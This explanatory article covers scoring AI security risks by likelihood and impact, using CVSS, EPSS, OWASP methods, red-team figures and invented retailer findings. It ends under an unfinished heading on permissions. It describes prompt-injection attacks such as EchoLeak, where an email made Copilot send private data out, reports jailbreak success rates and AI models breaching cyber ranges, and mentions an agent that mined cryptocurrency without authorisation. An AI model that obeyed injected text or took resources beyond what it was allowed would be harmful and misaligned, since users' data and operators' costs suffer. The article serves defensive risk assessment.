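# Scoring AI security risks by likelihood and impact

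## What a risk score is and why teams want a shared one

A risk score is a rating of something that might go wrong. Security teams use it to compare dangers and decide which to deal with first. Most scoring methods in computer security start by judging how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. The US government has recommended this approach for its own computer systems since at least 2002, and teams that protect AI systems now use it too. The warnings these teams receive often come from people who disagree about what matters. An outside researcher may call a weakness in a chatbot an emergency, while the engineer who built the chatbot considers it trivial.

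The disagreement matters more because there are so many warnings. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU, whose count runs slightly lower, recorded 48,150 in the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable. *Prioritizing patching*, by the security vendor Sophos, cites research finding that the median organisation can fix about 15% of its open vulnerabilities a month. A team therefore has to leave most vulnerabilities unfixed for a while, and it needs a way to choose which to fix first.

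### Likelihood, impact, risk and severity

A finding is a reported weakness or attack scenario that a team must decide how to handle. It may be a coding error, an overly broad permission, or a plausible account of how a stranger could misuse the company's chatbot.

Likelihood is the probability that a stated harmful event happens within a stated period. Nobody can check the claim "an attack on the chatbot is likely" without knowing which attack is meant and by when. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also ties likelihood to a time frame, such as the next six months or year. It splits the estimate into the chance that somebody attempts the attack and the chance that the attempt, once made, does harm.

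Impact is the harm done if the event happens, measured in money, people affected or another stated unit. NIST counts harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the system's owner, which matters when other people's data is at risk. NIST describes risk as a function of likelihood and impact.

Severity is how bad a weakness is in itself, regardless of how likely an attack is in a given organisation. For example, a flaw might give complete control of a server to anyone who can reach it. One copy of the server faces the internet and holds customer accounts, while another sits in a locked laboratory with no network connection and holds only test data. The flaw is equally severe in both, but only the internet-facing server poses much risk. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, notes in *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) that even a severe weakness may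 not be a serious risk if no attacker is in a position to use it, or if an attack would barely affect the business.

"Severity" does not have one settled meaning. NIST treats the severity of a vulnerability as dependent on context, while OWASP uses "severity" in its rating method for the final combination of likelihood and impact. Two colleagues who both say "high severity" may therefore mean different things. If one means only that the vulnerability is bad in itself, the team can't tell from that rating whether to drop other work.

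### CVE and CVSS

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which has one record for each vulnerability. Security professionals use the records to make sure that they are discussing the same issue, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. More than 400 organisations in 40 countries can assign CVE numbers, according to the program's 25th-anniversary report. The catalogue covers only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so a weakness specific to one company's own chatbot and known only inside that company has no entry. The growing volume of records has also put pressure on their quality, and in September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA set out a framework for improving it, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026).

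The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US-based non-profit FIRST, is the standard severity score for these vulnerabilities. An analyst picks a value for each of several fixed metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how badly an attack would compromise the secrecy of data. CVSS converts those choices into a number from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, a score from 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. People usually quote the base score, which covers only the innate characteristics of the flaw. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, supplies only base metrics, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. If a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD assumes the worst and rates it 10.0.

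The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or for the organisation it affects. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes it as a reasonable worst case in an environment with no protections. Unless the user supplies information about the threat, the score is calculated as if attackers already had a working exploit, although only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. (That range is higher than VulnCheck's 1.4%, presumably because exploit code can exist without anyone using it in an attack.) FIRST wants users to add what they know through further metrics for the threat and the local environment. In its worked example, a flaw that scores 9.3 falls to 8.7 when a firewall protects the system, and to 8.6 when an attacker could reach it only from the machine's own console.

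For most organisations, a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach is a very different worry from one that requires access to a particular console, yet their scores differ by only 0.7. FIRST states in a section heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", and NVD likewise says that CVSS is not a measure of risk. Abdullahi (2026) concludes in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that teams also need data on exploitation, on the exposure of their systems and on the effect on the business before they set priorities.

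### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. For example, a support chatbot that explains the returns policy becomes an agent once it can also look up an order, change an address and issue a refund. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for public bodies, points out that agents often hold elevated credentials and connect to databases and other live systems. An attacker who takes control of an agent can use those credentials to copy data out or move on to other machines. A risk score should therefore account for the agent's permissions, because the harm from the same manipulated sentence depends heavily on them.

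Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The operator's rules, the customer's question and any fetched documents all reach the model as input, and models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions in it from malicious ones. Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types the instruction into the conversation, or indirect, where the attacker plants it in a web page, file or email for the model to process.

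EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in 2025, was an indirect attack. According to NCSC-IE, the attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email to answer it and followed the instructions. Copilot then gathered private information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's servers, without the victim having to click on anything.

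Weaknesses like this are hard to assess with routines developed for ordinary software. *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), warns that assessors whose criteria come from traditional IT may miss threats specific to AI, whose behaviour is often non-deterministic. A tester who sees an injection fail once has learned little, because the same injection may work on another try.

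### Where two-factor scoring comes from

*Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002), the first edition of NIST's Special Publication 800-30, sets out the method in a form that many later schemes resemble. An assessor rates the likelihood of an attack High, Medium or Low, based on the attacker's motivation and ability and the strength of the safeguards, and then rates the impact on the same three levels. The assessor converts the likelihood rating to 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1 and the impact rating to 100, 50 or 10, and multiplies the two numbers. A medium likelihood and a high impact give 0.5 × 100 = 50, which counts as Medium risk because High begins above 50. Laid out as a grid, the results form a risk matrix. The likelihood numbers look more like labels than estimates, although Stoneburner and colleagues call them probabilities, because a probability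 of 1.0 means certainty and a "High" rating means only that a capable, motivated attacker faces ineffective safeguards.

NIST replaced that edition in September 2012. The revised guide still uses likelihood and impact, but its general model gives no formula for combining them, and organisations may choose their own methods. It also cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement", because they depend on the data, the technique and the skill of the assessors.

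OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, written for application security, starts with the equation Risk = Likelihood × Impact and breaks each side into eight factors. Four likelihood factors cover the attackers' skill, their motive, the access they need and the size of the group. The other four describe the weakness, including how easy it is to discover and whether anyone would notice an attacker using it. Four impact factors describe technical damage and four describe damage to the business. The tester rates each factor from 0 to 9 and averages the ratings. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.

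In OWASP's worked example, the eight likelihood ratings average 4.375, which is medium. The technical impact averages 7.25 and the business impact 2.25. The finding is rated High if the tester uses the technical figure and Low if they use the business figure. OWASP prefers the business figure when the tester has good information about the business, so the finding in this case is rated Low. Several of the example's ratings are not among the options the method offers for those factors, but the example still shows that the final label can depend heavily on a choice its readers never see.

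### What sharing adds

One person can use such a method alone, but a shared score requires everyone who rates or reads findings to use the same scale, definitions and record of reasons. The scale lets people compare a leak of customer data with a bill that runs over budget. The definitions ensure that they are discussing the same event over the same period. The record shows why someone chose a rating, so a colleague who disagrees can challenge the reason as well as the number.

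NIST particularly values a record of how scores were reached. An organisation that states its method openly and requires a rationale for every value can make its assessments more reproducible, so that different experts reach the same result from the same data, and more repeatable, so that next year's assessment can be compared with this year's. Such a method is shared only within the organisation. OWASP would like a universal system, but acknowledges that a vulnerability critical to one organisation may hardly matter to another, and advises each to adapt the factors and weights to its own business.

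Supporters claim that shared risk scores have four benefits. The most obvious is a better order of work. OWASP promises a prioritised list, and says that a rating system will save time and "eliminate arguing about priorities". The second is easier communication, because managers who cannot follow the technical detail can understand a score and the reasons for it. FIRST says that adding threat and environmental information to CVSS makes priorities easier to explain and defend. The third is less alarm fatigue, which is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after many that needed no action. OWASP expects its method to stop minor risks from distracting the business, and by extension one might hope that staff will keep responding to findings in the top band if there are few of them. The fourth is help with justifying spending. Stoneburner and colleagues say that one aim of risk management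 is to help managers justify spending in the IT budget, and OWASP holds that business risk is what justifies investment in fixes.

These claims come from the methods' publishers, and any of them could be false. OWASP offers no measurements showing that rating systems end arguments. Its page opens with a disclaimer about years of debate over how to weight attacker skill, one of the sixteen factors, and directs readers to other methods, including NIST's.

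### Four invented findings

The example here is a fictional online retailer with a customer-support agent that reads incoming messages, looks up accounts and replies. The findings and their figures are also invented. Each likelihood is the probability that the event happens at least once in the coming year, and each impact is the total cost to the company over that year if it does.

| Finding | Event | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
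|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prompt injection leaks customer records | 15% | $2 million |
| B | Users trick the agent into embarrassing text | 90% | $20,000 |
| C | A poisoned open-source model package takes over the build server | 1% | $15 million |
| D | Usage bills run out of control | 40% | $50,000 |

Finding A resembles EchoLeak. A message to the support desk carries hidden instructions, and the agent sends other customers' details to the attacker. Finding B has a precedent in Tay, the chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users flooded it with abuse, and within 24 hours it was producing offensive tweets and Microsoft had to withdraw it. NCSC-IE classes that case as data poisoning, because Tay learned from what users wrote to it. The retailer's agent does not learn that way, so Finding B is similar to the Tay case only in the embarrassment it causes.

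Finding C concerns the build server, the machine that assembles the company's software before release. An engineer downloads a free model package, the malicious code inside it runs, and the attacker can tamper with everything the company ships. In 2025, attackers whom researchers linked to the Lazarus Group, a state-aligned hacking group, published malicious packages in two public code libraries and used fake job-interview tasks to get developers to install them. Kressel and colleagues observe that most organisations have little or no way to determine the risks of running the models they acquire.

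Finding D is what NCSC-IE calls unbounded consumption, in which a model handles requests without limit and costs rise. Either an attacker or a fault in the agent can cause it. In 2025, the developers of a system called the Agentic Learning Ecosystem reported that one of their agents had begun mining cryptocurrency without authorisation, which raised their operating costs.

The real cases show that events of these kinds happen, but they don't support the 15% or the 1%, which are assumptions. Even with assumed figures, scoring only one factor is a problem, because the ranking depends on which factor is used. The findings rank B, D, A, C by likelihood and in the reverse order, C, A, D, B, by impact.

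## Likelihood: how probable an attack on an AI system is

A real team would need evidence for the 15% likelihood of Finding A, the leak of customer records through prompt injection. It would also need to decide what the percentage refers to. An engineer who says that an injection has "a 1% chance" may mean that one malicious message in a hundred works, while a manager may think it means that the company has a 1% chance of a leak this year. Converting the first figure into the second takes some arithmetic and a few more assumptions.

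### From one message to a whole year

The per-attempt success rate is the chance that a single try works. The chance that at least one of many tries works is usually much higher. Call the per-attempt rate p and the number of tries n. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chances of the next, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is 63%. That chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300. A test in which 300 injections all fail therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe, because a system with a 1% attack success rate would pass it about one time in twenty.

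Real attackers break the independence assumption because they learn from failed attempts. Someone whose first message fails can read the agent's reply, guess which words gave the message away and write a better one. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, ten tries give a 43% chance of success, compared with 10% if the chance stays at 1%.

The assumption can also overstate the attacker's chances. If 1% of phrasings always work and the rest never do, an attacker who sends the same phrasing a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of success. Defenders may also block the account after the tenth strange message. So 63% is a useful reference point, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

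None of this yet gives a yearly likelihood for the retailer, because nobody may attack it at all. NIST's split between the chance of an attempt and the chance that the attempt does harm is useful here. Finding A's 15% comes from a 30% chance that someone targets the agent during the year and a 50% chance that such an attacker succeeds:

0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

The 50% is the chance that at least one of the attacker's messages succeeds. If each message has a 1% chance of succeeding, reaching 50% takes 69 independent messages. Multiplying the 30% chance of an attack by 1% instead of 50% would give a yearly likelihood of 0.3%, which is fifty times too low. Using the 63% from the earlier calculation as the yearly likelihood would assume that an attack with 100 attempts is certain to happen that year.

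The probability of an attack also depends on the length of the period considered. If the risk stays constant, a 15% chance in a year is the same as about 1.3% in a month or 39% over three years.

### Exploitation data

For ordinary software, teams can consult evidence of which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE within the next 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, describes it as a machine-learning model that uses about 1,400 signals, including databases of exploit code and reports from threat researchers.

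EPSS is much better than CVSS at identifying which vulnerabilities to patch. *Introducing EPSS v4*, from Empirical Security, a company that helps develop EPSS, compares the two on about 239,000 CVEs. A policy of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more selects 50.7% of the CVEs and catches 74.6% of all the CVEs that attackers exploit in the following 30 days, but attackers exploit only about 6% of those selected. With the EPSS cut-off set to catch roughly the same share of exploited CVEs, a team has to fix only 6% of the CVEs, and attackers exploit 47% of those.

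Raising the CVSS cut-off doesn't solve the problem. In a separate comparison that Empirical Security publishes, a team that fixed only the CVEs rated Critical (9 and above) would fix 14.4% of CVEs but only 40.4% of the exploited ones.

These figures come from people who build EPSS and sell services around it. The result is still plausible, since CVSS was designed to measure severity, not to predict attacks. EPSS version 5, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an accuracy score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

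An EPSS score is a probability with a stated period, which makes it closer to a true likelihood than most scores in computer security. But it covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so even a vulnerability with a 90% score poses no risk to a retailer that doesn't run the affected software. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents EPSS as a measure of threat and leaves the rest of the risk analysis to other methods. The model is also trained on detected exploitation, so it probably underestimates the likelihood of attacks that few people are equipped to notice.

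The scores can change for reasons unrelated to attackers. The *CVE-2026-5213* page on the tracking site cvelogic shows that vulnerability's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 of the scoring model came out. The new model probably caused the jump, but a team that acts whenever a score rises tenfold would still have treated it as an emergency.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) offers simpler evidence. CISA adds a vulnerability once it has evidence that attackers have used it, so an entry confirms that exploitation happens. Entries come late, because somebody has to suffer the attack and report it first. The catalogue's coverage is also limited. Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat research group, argues that several sources of exploitation evidence give defenders a more complete picture than KEV alone, especially outside the United States.

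Estimates of even the basic rate of exploitation vary by source. Empirical Security's data shows around 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited a month, about 5% of the CVEs in its comparison, while VulnCheck's estimate was 1.4%. The two presumably define exploitation differently.

For Finding A, the main limitation is that both EPSS and KEV cover only weaknesses with a CVE number. They can help the retailer with the web server and database behind its agent, but the agent's own tendency to obey a customer's hidden instructions has no entry to look up. (AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, brings in evidence about exploitation through a threat multiplier.)

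### Red-team results

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could do. AI developers report some of the results when they release a model, often in a document called a system card. These results come closest to measuring a per-attempt success rate.

OpenAI reports that its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, in this case rules against helping with hacking. If every request that a model doesn't refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the attacker's success rate per attempt fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

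Over ten independent tries, though, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls only from over 99% to 59%, so persistence offsets much of the better model's protection. Reading "91.5%" as "nearly solved" mistakes a per-attempt rate for a yearly one.

The figure is also an average over the requests OpenAI chose to include. OpenAI says it red-teamed Astra with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and new attacks from its automated red-teaming systems. A model can do well against old jailbreaks because its developers have already trained it to resist them. An outsider with a new idea might succeed much more often than the average, and an unskilled attacker much less often. It is hard to know whether the published rate overstates or understates the risk without knowing who the attackers will be.

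The figure is also hard for the retailer to use because it measures refusals to help a user with hacking, whereas Finding A concerns instructions hidden in a customer's message. It also leaves out the retailer's own setup, including which accounts the agent can read and whether anything checks its replies. The retailer could better support the 50% in Finding A by attacking its own agent with realistic support messages and counting the leaks. Even a perfect test would not support the 30%, because a red team cannot measure how many strangers will attempt an attack.

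### Expert judgement

For some findings, such as Finding C, the poisoned model package that takes over the build server, a team has hardly any data and has to ask people who know the field. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. The assessor breaks an accident into a chain of events, estimates each one and writes down the assumptions. When there is little historical data, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over exact probabilities.

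The retailer might reach its 1% for Finding C by multiplying three estimates: a 10% chance that an engineer downloads a poisoned package during the year, a 20% chance that the package then runs on the build server, and a 50% chance that the security tools fail to stop it. A colleague who finds the result absurd can then object to a specific estimate. For example, an engineer who knows that nobody can install anything on the build server without approval would say the 20% is too high.

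Breaking an estimate into parts can make it look more exact than it is. If each of the three numbers is half what it should be, the true likelihood is 8%, and if each is twice what it should be, it is about 0.1%. The 1% for Finding C is therefore better described as "between 0.1% and 10%". That range spans two orders of magnitude, but it is still narrow enough to separate Finding C from the 90% likelihood that a user tricks the agent into writing embarrassing text.

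Government experts often express likelihood in words rather than numbers. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. That gives the retailer a reason to raise its estimates, but no guidance on whether 30% should become 35% or 60%. Experts may also give different figures for the same finding, and they may rate a risk as more likely because it has been widely discussed recently.

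### Votes and incidents in the OWASP Top 10

OWASP (2026) published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. It ranks the most serious security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Earlier versions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time OWASP also checked practitioners' votes against a large set of incident records, a comparison that is rarely possible.

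According to the security vendor ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category of risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records, and the other 14% or so lacked enough detail. Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks mattered most. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use in the decision.

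OWASP gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise override the practitioners' collective judgement. The incident data carries a quarter of the weight, which is enough to move a risk when the data and the vote differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list.

A hypothetical example shows how much this favors a popular choice. If one risk scores 10 out of 10 from voters and 0 from incident records, and another scores 6 from voters and 10 from the records, the first totals 7.5 and the second 7.0. The risk with no recorded incidents still ranks higher.

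Prompt injection took first place for the third edition in a row, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Misinformation, where a model gives false answers that people or other programs act on, ranked far higher by incidents than by the vote, according to the security vendor Invicti. It rose from ninth place to seventh. Unbounded consumption, the category of the retailer's Finding D, rose from tenth to sixth.

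Votes and incidents agreed better on other risks. They matched closely for sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second, and for excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. In a statement that OWASP published, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk where judgement and the record agree most clearly.

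### Do good defences explain the missing incidents?

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes the scarcity of prompt injection incidents to the effort that goes into stopping them. It says this effort leaves few successful attacks for public databases to record, so the count understates the danger. The reasoning is sound in principle, since a town with an excellent fire brigade may have few serious fires and still need the brigade.

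The same argument could justify a high likelihood score for any risk that has few incidents, so it needs testing. If it is right, companies with good defences should have logs full of blocked injections, and companies with poor defences should suffer successful ones. There are presumably many poorly defended companies, so a fair number of incidents should still reach the databases. Neither the vote nor the incident count measures blocked attempts.

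Sensitive information disclosure is an awkward comparison for OWASP because its incident record matches its rank, even though companies also work hard to prevent data leaks and face legal trouble when they fail. Effort alone evidently does not keep incidents out of the databases. OWASP could reply that many leaks are accidents, with no attacker for the defences to stop, and that breach laws force companies to report them.

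The low count may also have other explanations. Injection is a method of attack and disclosure is a result, so a single event can be both. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an injected email led to the disclosure of private data. If a classifier files such cases by result, they count toward disclosure, the category below injection, instead of injection. Victims may also never notice an injection, or attackers may have easier ways in. Over the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

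OWASP's explanation is harder to accept as it stands because Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, incidents must be staying down because of the defences around the models, such as limits on what an agent may read or change, rather than because of the models themselves.

OWASP's explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true. Even if it is, it doesn't justify a high likelihood for everyone. If good defences stop most injections, a company that has them is unlikely to suffer a leak. The low incident count is fair evidence of this, but only for companies with those defences. The retailer should therefore state whether its 15% assumes its current defences, because a colleague may be thinking of the same agent with none. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but the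 retailer can't use that ranking to settle the estimate because it doesn't show how probable an attack is.

### Why estimates expire

An estimate of how likely an attack is can become badly out of date within months as AI models get better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this ability by having models try to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

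The Last Ones range had weak defences and a route that AISI had planted for the models to find. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route, and experts reviewed the security of its design. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

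Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions of the test matter to anyone who wants to turn 12 out of 12 into a likelihood. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several others:

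- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- An error in the setup let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to break into first.

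The models had no login details, but because of that error they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network. It also reports AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing a test doesn't reveal the most a model can do. AISI thought even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

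So the result is a per-attempt success rate for an attacker with an unrestricted model and a head start, against a network that nobody is guarding, and not a yearly likelihood for any company. Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

The test does clearly show how fast the answer changed. A team that had judged AI attackers by GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer would have thought a network like Zero Energy safe from them, but that judgement was wrong by mid-November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The security company Irregular found a similar jump on tests that use real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

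The Zero Energy result is relevant to the retailer's figures, even though it involved an AI system attacking an ordinary network and Finding A involves a person attacking an AI system. An attack that costs a few hundred dollars in computing may be worth trying on companies that no skilled human would have spent a week attacking, which would raise the 30% chance of being targeted. Better attackers would also raise the 50% figure. The NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

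Attacks on real companies have not yet risen in the same way. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, but that experts had not at that point seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. A team that relies on incident records would leave its likelihood estimates unchanged, while one that relies on tests of AI models would raise them.

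The retailer could reasonably do either. If it decided that cheaper attacks had raised its chance of being targeted from 30% to 45%, Finding A's likelihood would rise from 15% to 22.5% without any change to the agent. If it also added a check on outgoing messages that halved an attacker's chance of success, the likelihood would drop to about 11%. For now it keeps the 15%, records the two numbers behind it and the date, December 2026, and plans to review both numbers in March.

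## Impact: how much harm an attack would do

The $2 million impact of Finding A, the leak of customer records, is the 40,000 records that the retailer's agent can read multiplied by a cost of $50 each. Colleagues who question that figure may mean different things by "impact", which can cover many kinds of harm and can describe a mild or a disastrous version of the same event.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

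Security professionals traditionally sort harm into three kinds, which they call the CIA triad. A loss of confidentiality means somebody sees information they shouldn't. A loss of integrity means somebody alters or corrupts data or software. A loss of availability means people can't use a system when they need it. CVSS rates the impact of a software flaw on these same three properties.

The triad works well for Finding A, a loss of confidentiality, and for Finding C, the poisoned model package. Finding C is a loss of integrity because the attacker tampers with the company's software, and the attacker can probably also steal data and shut systems down. But an assessor who used only the triad would give Finding B a zero. When users trick the agent into writing embarrassing text, nobody reads a secret, changes a record or interrupts the service, yet the retailer expects to lose $20,000. Finding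 D, the runaway bills, also costs money while everything keeps working, at least until the company reaches its spending limit and the agent stops replying.

Wrong answers can also cause harm. If the agent tells a customer with a nut allergy that a snack is safe, the customer could end up in hospital even though the product database is accurate, there is no attacker and the service is running normally. An assessor could count false output as a loss of "integrity", but colleagues who use the word in its usual sense would leave this harm out. The danger is greater when the agent acts on its mistakes, for example by cancelling orders, because nobody can catch the error first.

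Some of the harm also falls on people outside the company. The $50 per record covers the retailer's letters, lawyers and lost business. If a violent former partner learns a customer's new address, the customer suffers far more than $50 of harm, but the retailer's figures don't include it unless the customer sues. A team that follows NIST and counts harm to individuals needs to record it separately, perhaps as the number of people affected.

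OWASP's rating method scores business impact on four factors: financial damage, reputational damage, breaches of regulations and violations of privacy. Legal and reputational harm is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how regulators, customers and journalists react, so the same leak might pass almost unnoticed or end in court.

### Typical, expected and worst-case impact

That uncertainty means one event can have several defensible impact figures. The typical impact is the harm the event usually does. The expected impact is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The worst-case impact is the harm in the worst outcome the scorer considers credible.

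For Finding A, suppose that a successful attacker always copies all 40,000 records. In 90% of such leaks the retailer pays $1 million in total. In the other 10%, a regulator fines the company, customers sue and the total reaches $11 million. The expected impact is:

0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $11 million = $2 million

An engineer who has dealt with a few ordinary leaks might enter $1 million, a financial analyst $2 million and a company lawyer $11 million, even though they agree on every fact about the leak. If the form has a single box marked "impact", the engineer will probably think the lawyer is panicking, and the lawyer will think the engineer is careless. The form should state which figure to enter.

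The likelihood has to match the chosen impact. Finding A has a 15% chance of leading to a leak in a year, but only a tenth of leaks cost $11 million, so the yearly chance of an $11 million leak is 1.5%. Pairing 15% with $11 million makes that loss look ten times as likely as it is. Teams can easily make this mistake by combining a CVSS base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case, with a likelihood taken from their records of ordinary incidents.

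Expected impact is the best single figure for comparing findings when a team has the numbers to calculate it. It can still mislead, because no leak in this example costs the $2 million average. A retailer with $5 million in the bank would survive the usual leak but go bankrupt after the bad one, so it should record the worst case next to the average.

It is also hard to decide where a worst case stops. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* warns that attackers can chain several lower-severity vulnerabilities to cause a high-severity impact. For example, a flaw that reveals only staff usernames might be the first step towards the payment system. But if scorers follow every imaginable chain to its end, they will rate almost every finding as catastrophic and the scores will stop being useful. A sensible limit is to count only steps for which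 the team has some evidence, such as a known network connection or a successful test.

### Merging several harms into one rating

Teams that can't put a price on every harm often rate each kind of harm from 0 to 10 and then combine the ratings. They can take the highest, add them up or average them. The table applies all three methods to Finding C and two other invented cases.

| Case | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Harm to outsiders | Highest | Sum | Average |
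|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the retailer's secret pricing plans | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Takeover of the build server (Finding C) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Minor fault in the agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |

The theft has the same highest rating as the takeover, although the takeover does serious harm of every kind, and the same sum and average as the minor fault. None of these figures alone is enough to tell all three apart. The average is especially risky for findings that do one kind of severe damage, because every category that doesn't apply lowers it. The theft's average of 2.25 would count as low on OWASP's bands.

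Sums have the opposite weakness, because they grow with the number of categories. If a form has separate lines for privacy, legal cost and reputation, one leak may add points on all three for largely the same harm. Adding works better when impact is measured in money, because a team can check that it hasn't counted the same fine twice.

A weighted average lets a team give more influence to the harms it cares about most, but the weights can determine the ranking. If confidentiality has a weight of 40% and the other categories 20% each, the theft scores 3.6 and the minor fault 2.4. If availability has the 40% instead, the theft scores 1.8 and the fault 2.2, so the fault ranks higher. A manager who sees only the final scores cannot tell that the weights determined the ranking.

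For a first sorting, the highest rating is the safest choice, because low ratings in other categories can't cancel out a disaster. The team should keep the separate ratings next to it to distinguish the theft from the takeover. Whichever method the team uses, it then assigns the result to an impact category on a risk matrix or combines it with the likelihood in a calculation.

### Why permissions set the impact

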